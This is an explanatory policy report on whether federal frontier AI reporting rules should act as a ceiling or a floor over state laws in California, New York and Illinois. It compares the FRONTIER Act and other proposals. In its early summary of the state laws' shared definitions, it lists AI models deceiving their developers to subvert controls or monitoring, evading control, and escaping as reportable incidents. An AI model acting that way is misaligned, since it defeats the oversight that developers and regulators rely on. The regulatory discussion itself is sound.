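# Ceiling or floor: should federal frontier AI reporting rules cap what states can require?

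## What are a ceiling and a floor, and which reporting duties would they govern?

Frontier AI reporting rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish safety documents and notify a government agency of serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such rules. Congress has not, although some members have introduced bills. If Congress does act, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws. A federal ceiling would replace them and bar states from requiring more, while a federal floor would set a national minimum and let stricter state duties continue. Both are forms of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

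### Preemption

The authority for preemption is the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution. It makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them, regardless of state law. Because the clause only ranks laws, a bill in committee cannot displace state law, and neither can a president's statement that state regulation has gone too far. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where a statute authorizes those regulations.

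In express preemption, Congress names in the statute the state laws it displaces, often adding a savings clause that lists the state laws it leaves alone. If the statute is silent or unclear, a court may still find implied preemption. It may conclude that Congress regulated a whole field so thoroughly that it left the states no room (field preemption), or that the state law conflicts with the federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do (conflict preemption). The Supreme Court found implied preemption of a state registration duty in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), barring Pennsylvania from enforcing its registration scheme for foreign residents because Congress had enacted a national one the year before. That decision relied heavily on foreign relations, though, so it applies only partly to company filings.

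To see how a ceiling differs from a floor, suppose Congress required developers to report a serious incident within 10 days, when State A already required a report within 5 days and State B allowed 20.

- Under a ceiling, neither state's deadline has any force. Developers have 10 days everywhere, and State A cannot shorten the period by passing a new law.
- Under a floor, State B's 20 days give way to the federal 10, while State A's 5 days stand. A developer that operates in State A must report there by day 5. It may well send the same report to everybody on day 5, and then the strictest state sets the pace for the country.
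- If Congress wrote no preemption clause at all, State A's deadline would probably survive, because a developer that reports on day 5 has obeyed both laws. A court could still strike it down if it were persuaded that Congress chose 10 days deliberately, say to give developers time to investigate before they file.

Deadlines are easy to compare because the shorter one is stricter. Now suppose that State A also required an outside auditor to review each incident, and the federal law did not address audits. A floor would leave the audit requirement in place. Under a ceiling, the result would depend on how broadly Congress defined the subject that states could not regulate. The requirement might survive if that subject were incident reporting, but not if it were the safety of frontier models. Congress would therefore have to decide how far a ceiling extends as well as whether to have one, and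 much of the ceiling's practical effect would depend on its scope.

Two of the three states have already imposed ceilings on their cities and counties. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) preempts any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, makes regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state. A federal ceiling would restrict states in roughly the same way, but the comparison is imperfect because a city gets its powers from its state, while a state's power to legislate does not come from Congress.

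### The common template

California came first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but complained in an accompanying memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on a rewrite that would bring the act into line with California's, and she signed that version on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built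 on the same core template, and long passages of the enacted texts match word for word.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

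The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

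A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer treats as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models that the company runs only internally. The developer must review the framework every year, publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, and comply with the framework. The duty to comply gives the laws much of their force, since none of the three legislatures defined what a safe model is. Large developers write their own commitments, and the state can penalize them for breaking those commitments.

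Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only list intended uses, restrictions, supported languages and contact information. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain the redactions. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

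Incident reporting applies to all frontier developers too. The three definitions of a critical safety incident are identical and cover four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
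- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Because of the injury condition, the theft of a leading model's weights would not trigger a report in any of the three states if nobody came to physical harm. Nor would a model that escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone, unless it did so through deception of the kind just described. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, compared the state laws with a federal draft of June 2026 in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It noted that the draft dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out deception by the model. A federal rule can therefore be stricter than a state's on one point and laxer on another, which complicates any plan to keep only the "stricter" state duties.

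The table sets out the main terms of each law as enacted.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
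| Documents to publish | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency receiving incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
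| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |

The 24-hour report goes to whichever police or public safety agency suits the emergency, which may not be the office that handles ordinary incident reports. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents in all three states but faces none of these penalties if it fails to do so. Even for large developers, the penalties are small relative to revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer, and $3 million is 0.6%. However, penalties can add up across violations, and it is not yet known how the attorneys general will count them.

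These three laws passed partly because they were moderate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those close to what leading companies already did had become law. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois kept that requirement. CSIS sees this record as a reason for Congress to learn from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

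### Where the three laws part

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them three, but the gap can be wider than 12 days because the clocks start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company had strong grounds for suspicion on a Monday but confirmed the incident three weeks later, its report would be due in New York and Illinois by that first Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on confirmation and then had 15 more days.

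*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, identifies Illinois as the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents but can insist on security measures, such as review on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

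The auditor checks whether the developer has published what the act requires and followed its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but need not judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even this limited duty has been hard to enact. According to CSIS, lawmakers removed an evaluation requirement from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California lawmakers added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Both states now require only that developers disclose whether and how they used outside evaluators.

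New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require large developers to register and disclose their owners. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Each developer also pays a share of the cost of running the program, including the regulator's staff, and a missing or false filing can cost $1,000 a day. The statements show the regulator who the companies are and whom to call, but they reveal little about the safety of any model.

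The most open-ended provision in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. The act's examples include gathering information after an incident and having frameworks submitted directly to the office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, finds the final act closer to California's than the original was, but still markedly different in places. Neither California nor Illinois gave its agency a comparable power. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's reporting duties could therefore grow without another vote by its legislature, and a federal ceiling would have to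 account for rules that don't exist yet.

California and Illinois protect employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, and they require large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

All three legislatures also planned for a federal law. A state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will accept this as compliance. A developer that falls short of that standard violates state law, so the state attorney general can act.

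In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reporting, and developers must still send New York a copy of each federal report. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. The 15-day federal deadline in the June 2026 draft would match California's but would probably be too slow for New York and Illinois. These clauses spare companies some duplicate work and let each state decide what counts as equivalent. Under a federal ceiling, Congress would take that decision away from the states.

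### Why the choice arises now

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the other two take effect in less than four weeks, on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers and that Attorney General Letitia James had formed a team to enforce the state's law.

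New York may also expand its demands. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported Hochul's remark that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea that had dropped out of discussion after SB 1047. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would add audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use. A ceiling enacted next year would displace existing duties and also block proposals like these, which a floor would allow.

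The federal government has acted on AI without creating a reporting statute. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and another in June 2026 established a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The task force can sue, but it must still show that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law. A preemption clause passed by Congress would provide that legal basis. The Future of Privacy Forum judged that the clause in the June draft, which covered state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, would probably affect these three acts most.

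Supporters of state action also want Congress to legislate. At the signing in Chicago, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, written for an advocacy group that favors both state and federal AI safety laws, Knapp (2026) argued that the three states are converging on a national standard and that the fight over preemption could sink a federal bill that is needed anyway. The states have converged on definitions and documents, but less so on deadlines, audits and rulemaking, where a ceiling would change the most. For now, a company that trains a frontier model must report to California, and from January 1 it may have to report to New York and Illinois as well, while no federal statute requires similar reports to the federal government.

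## What has Congress proposed, and how did one bill move from a ceiling to a floor?

Congress began with a ceiling that would have blocked state AI safety rules without putting federal ones in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models and systems. Senators tried tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

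The White House kept asking for preemption. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump created the task force to sue states and told his advisers to draft legislation overriding conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI. In March 2026, the White House made the request to Congress in a published framework. Neither the order nor the framework could override a state law by itself.

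In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, in Bullock's account, administration officials had dismissed national security worries about AI and mostly tried to preempt state safety laws. After April, members of Congress began to pair preemption with federal duties for developers.

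### The June draft: a three-year ceiling

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the 269-page text would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated the use or deployment of models, for example by setting rules for how hospitals use AI in diagnosis.

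Trahan's office published a list of the state laws the draft would affect. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content. The office said Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between preempting and federalizing. The office seems to have used "federalize" for laws for which the sponsors offered a federal substitute, but the three state acts would still have lost their force.

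The substitute resembled the state laws in many ways. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would have had to publish a frontier AI framework covering the same kinds of catastrophic risk. All developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the risk was imminent. It would also have protected whistleblowers and let state attorneys general receive the reports and enforce the federal standards.

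It went further than the states on outside checks. Every large developer would have had to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a federal license, to review its compliance twice a year. These auditors would also have judged whether the developer's framework was adequate, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

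The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have licensed the auditors and received the incident reports. The draft would also have ended CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. Unless Congress renewed the arrangement, states would therefore have regained their power to legislate when CAISI's authorities expired.

Advocates of state regulation objected more to the preemption clause than to the federal duties. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance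 for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

Opponents also polled the two sponsors' districts. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* reported that 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and that 63% of Trahan's felt the same way about their own state's laws. The question was worded as if the draft would weaken state law, which its sponsors disputed, so the answers are weak evidence of how voters would regard trading state duties for federal ones.

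The industry's reaction was also mixed. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" that came with the ceiling, fearing that audits could expose trade secrets.

### The July bill: more duties and a narrower ceiling

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. The bill kept the frontier AI part of the June draft but changed it substantially. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and to the science committee.

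The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' computing threshold for a frontier model. It sorts developers into three tiers, mostly by how much they spend on AI. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | Transparency reports; incident reports |
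| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; annual compliance audit; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; registration and ownership filing |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization, with reports at least every six months |

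These tiers would not cover the same companies as the state laws. A young laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, though its revenue is far below the states' threshold of $500 million a year. An established software company might earn $2 billion a year, have trained one frontier model, and have spent $600 million on AI in the same three years. It would be large under the California, New York and Illinois laws but not under the bill. If the bill displaced those laws, the software company would no longer have to publish a framework. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

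The two kinds of outside review also differ. Compliance auditors would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. Independent verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. No state frontier law has such a test. The bill gives no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so the organizations would propose their own when they applied for a license.

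On many points the July bill equals or exceeds the strictest state law. It shortens the June draft's 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours, counted from the same point as in New York and Illinois. It also copies those states' ownership filing requirements but raises the penalty from $1,000 to $10,000 a day. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report deception by a model, which the Future of Privacy Forum had noted was missing from the June draft.

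The bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the three states only list the subjects a framework must cover. Each violation of the reporting duties could cost $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

In addition to requiring reports, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials, including the president, could not restrict a model on that ground in any other way, which would give developers some protection from improvised federal action.

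In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the revision for "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added". But the July bill dropped all of the June draft's whistleblower title, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, described as the draft's best-thought-out provision. Employees could still report an incident through the channel the bill opens to the public, but the bill would not protect their jobs if they did.

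### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 of the July bill replaces the June draft's broad phrase about model development with a list of covered subject areas. States and their cities and counties could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- **Risk transparency.** This covers what developers disclose, to a state or to the public, about their management of catastrophic risk, their test results, and the characteristics of a model that bear on such risk.
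- **Auditing and verification.** This covers outside assessment of a developer's risk controls, including any requirement to give auditors access to models or data. It also mentions certification or registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting.** This covers reports to government about safety or security incidents, and about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

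By design, the list covers most of what California, New York and Illinois enacted. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names all three laws as the clause's targets. The word "new" complicates this, because a company could owe duties under California's law long before Congress acted. It is uncertain how courts would read that word.

Section 9 would leave four kinds of state law alone:

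1. Laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. An ordinary data breach law that covers every company would be an example.
2. Rules on the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers and users, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. They may not impose duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing a model.
3. Laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI systems, such as age verification and limits on sexual content.
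4. Rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The narrower clause would probably spare some laws that the June draft would have displaced. The "kill switch" that Governor Hochul has suggested for New York would be a rule about how to build a model, so the June language clearly covers it. It is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report under July's list, so New York might be able to require one, although developers would surely argue that a federal law with its own emergency orders prevented the state from doing so. Section 9 would cover the proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act where it calls for audits by state-licensed auditors. State whistleblower protections appear to fall outside the section, because the covered areas concern disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

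In one respect, though, section 9 covers more than the federal duties do. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, and its incident reporting clause covers incidents involving any AI model. The federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. If a model trained with less than 10^26 operations escaped its developer's control, the developer would not have to report it to the federal government, and section 9 would stop a state from passing an AI law that required a report.

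The bill would also displace some state law outside section 9. It would make licensed verification organizations immune from suit under federal and state law for losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost property because a verifier had been careless, for example, could not sue the verifier in any state.

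Unlike the June draft, the July bill has no sunset, so states could regulate these subjects again only if Congress changed the law. Section 9 also has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would have at least a year before their first federal frameworks and audits were due, and the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to open its channel for incident reports. In the meantime, a developer could be free of the state duties and not yet subject to the federal ones.

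### The bargain and its supporters

The sponsors present the bill as an exchange in which states give up power to regulate a field and the federal government imposes binding duties nationwide, including on developers that no state regulates today. Trahan's office wrote that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", meaning that states would lose power only over subjects the Act itself covers.

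States could no longer write the rules, but they could still help enforce them. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the confidential incident reports and could sue developers under the federal law. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

The sponsors' statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) differ in emphasis. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". Trahan spoke of a "single, clear national standard to build on", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, spoke of uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but argued that Congress needed something that could pass.

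The bargain is easier to defend in its July form than it was in June. Steinhauser's test is that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. By that test, the bill does well on deadlines, penalties and the definition of an incident, but worse on companies such as the software firm above, which would escape duties they now owe. The test also covers only what states have enacted so far. A permanent ceiling would stop states from responding to risks that nobody has yet recognized, leaving Congress to notice and act.

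The exchange also depends on the federal duties surviving in court. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not withstand review. If judges struck down the federal duties but left section 9 in force, states would have given up authority in this area without getting federal duties in return.

The changes won over at least one critic, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. Trahan said in a release collected by Capitol Releases that her office had worked with the group to address its criticisms of the June draft, and she welcomed its support for the July bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the bill with improvements but objected to its preemption of state safeguards and its lack of any avenue for whistleblowers.

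Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would accept some ceilings, though. Its plan, *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, would limit federal control to areas with a clear link to national security: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; and loss of control. The state frontier laws address much the same risks, so ARI and the sponsors are closer on a ceiling than their public statements suggest. They differ more over its limits. ARI wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and it does not want compliance with federal rules to shield a developer from lawsuits under state law.

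### The Senate's separate talks

Senators negotiated a bill of their own. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on September 11 that it would create a "duty of care" requiring AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

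Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Because the text had not been published, nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would displace only frontier safety laws or much more. Either way, the exchange would differ from the one in the House. A duty of care is a general obligation to act with reasonable caution, and what it requires is usually decided case by case. States would give up specific deadlines and documents partly in return for a standard that courts or regulators had yet to define.

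Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan wrote that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

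*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still described the Senate bill as the most likely route to legislation that year. But by September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft the same day that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Londono (2026) responded to Cantwell for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, arguing that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it was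 a "unifying, preemptive statute". On that view, a federal law that let states add duties would not solve the problem that justified passing it.

### November: two proposals for a floor

Trahan, by contrast, released an updated section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026 that changes the bill from a ceiling to a floor. Stronger state standards would remain in force, and federal law would displace only weaker ones. Her office promised in the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full bill text would follow, but no text appears to have been published by December 6.

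So far, the change exists only in a summary. H.R. 9925, with Obernolte as its lead sponsor, still contains the ceiling. Trahan's office announced the change and referred to "her updated" act. Obernolte's position on the change is unclear, which matters because he helped build the bill around a uniform national standard.

If the update keeps the July duties, the new clause would replace California's 15-day deadline for incident reports with the federal 72 hours. New York could go ahead with state-licensed auditors if its rule counted as stronger than the federal one. The software company with $2 billion in annual revenue might still owe frameworks to the states, even though it fell below the federal threshold. A state with no frontier law would gain the federal protections and keep the right to add its own.

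Developers would gain less from a floor. Under the July proposal, they would have accepted federal audits and heavy daily penalties in exchange for one set of reporting rules. With a floor, they would face the federal duties and could still face stricter ones in any state that enacted them. A floor answers the main objection from groups such as ARI but removes the feature that Londono and others consider essential.

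On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a separate bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, and would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

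Maloy's support shows that a floor can attract Republicans who want to protect their own states' authority, though one sponsor is weak evidence of wider support in the party. The outline is also at an early stage, and Beyer said the three were still seeking comments on the legislative text and working with the committees responsible.

Trahan had been under pressure over preemption since June, when ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose it. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may also have made a floor look more attainable, since control in Congress will change in January. The current Congress ends in four weeks, on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors of both the ceiling and the floor will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

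Even after the change of control, a law on either model would probably need support from both parties, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. It would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. His administration has been asking Congress for preemption since 2025.

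## How much would differing state reports cost a handful of developers?

The best-known argument for a ceiling is that a company should not have to follow fifty sets of state rules for one product. In November 2025 President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and his executive order a month later called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones". Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, still expects a patchwork of state laws, because Congress is gridlocked and lawsuits can challenge only one state law at a time.

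The strongest form of the argument for a federal ceiling is that a developer trains a frontier model once, offers it to the whole country, and cannot afford to train another version for Illinois. Each state that legislates therefore adds its own forms, definitions and regulator for the same model. It is safest for the company to follow the strictest rule everywhere, so the legislature of one large state sets policy for people who never voted for it.

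Lawyers who advise developers agree with much of this description. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that California, New York and Illinois have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Supporters of the state laws agree and see this as an advantage. Knapp argued that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because a few states are setting one national standard. The two sides disagree about whether those states should have the power to set it and whether their laws will stay alike.

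The argument combines a complaint about money with one about authority. Cost estimates can test only the first, because a voter in Ohio would have no say in what New York requires even if state filings cost nothing.

### How many developers the laws cover

The only published count of models above 10^26 operations in the recent policy literature comes from CSIS. It reported that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, was tracking three in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three state laws use the 10^26 threshold, as does the FRONTIER Act for its lowest tier, so by this count each covers two developers.

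Two is a minimum, because leading developers, including Anthropic and Google, generally do not publish the computing power used to train their newest models, and Epoch AI can only count models for which it has an estimate. The state laws also cover a company from the moment it starts training a frontier model, which may be long before outsiders hear of it. CSIS mentions around fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and further training could push some of their successors above 10^26. Ten is probably a high estimate of the number of large developers.

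A better count of large developers should come soon, because New York's new office must publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois must publish one too.

The laws' geographic limits hardly change the number. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. California's law has no express geographic limit, so a chatbot offered nationwide falls under both laws.

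Supporters of the federal FRONTIER Act also stress how few companies it would affect. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said in the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it in Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* for covering those companies "through a coherent federal standard" and leaving everyone else alone. The small number of companies is a good defense of the federal duties, but it weakens the cost argument against state duties, which fall on much the same companies.

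At least one of those companies seems to find state law tolerable. Jung notes that Anthropic wants any preemption clause read narrowly, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Anthropic may have commercial reasons for this, such as believing that it can meet strict rules more easily than its rivals.

### Do the three laws conflict?

Two state laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose State A required a developer to publish details of a security flaw within 10 days, while State B banned publication until the developer had fixed it. If the repair took a month, the developer could not comply with both laws, however much it spent. With most differences between laws, though, a developer that meets the stricter rule also meets the looser one.

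The California, New York and Illinois laws differ, but their texts show no true conflict. A report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. No state forbids the audit that Illinois requires. New York and Illinois require nearly the same facts in their disclosure statements, though Illinois requires the statements every year and New York every two years.

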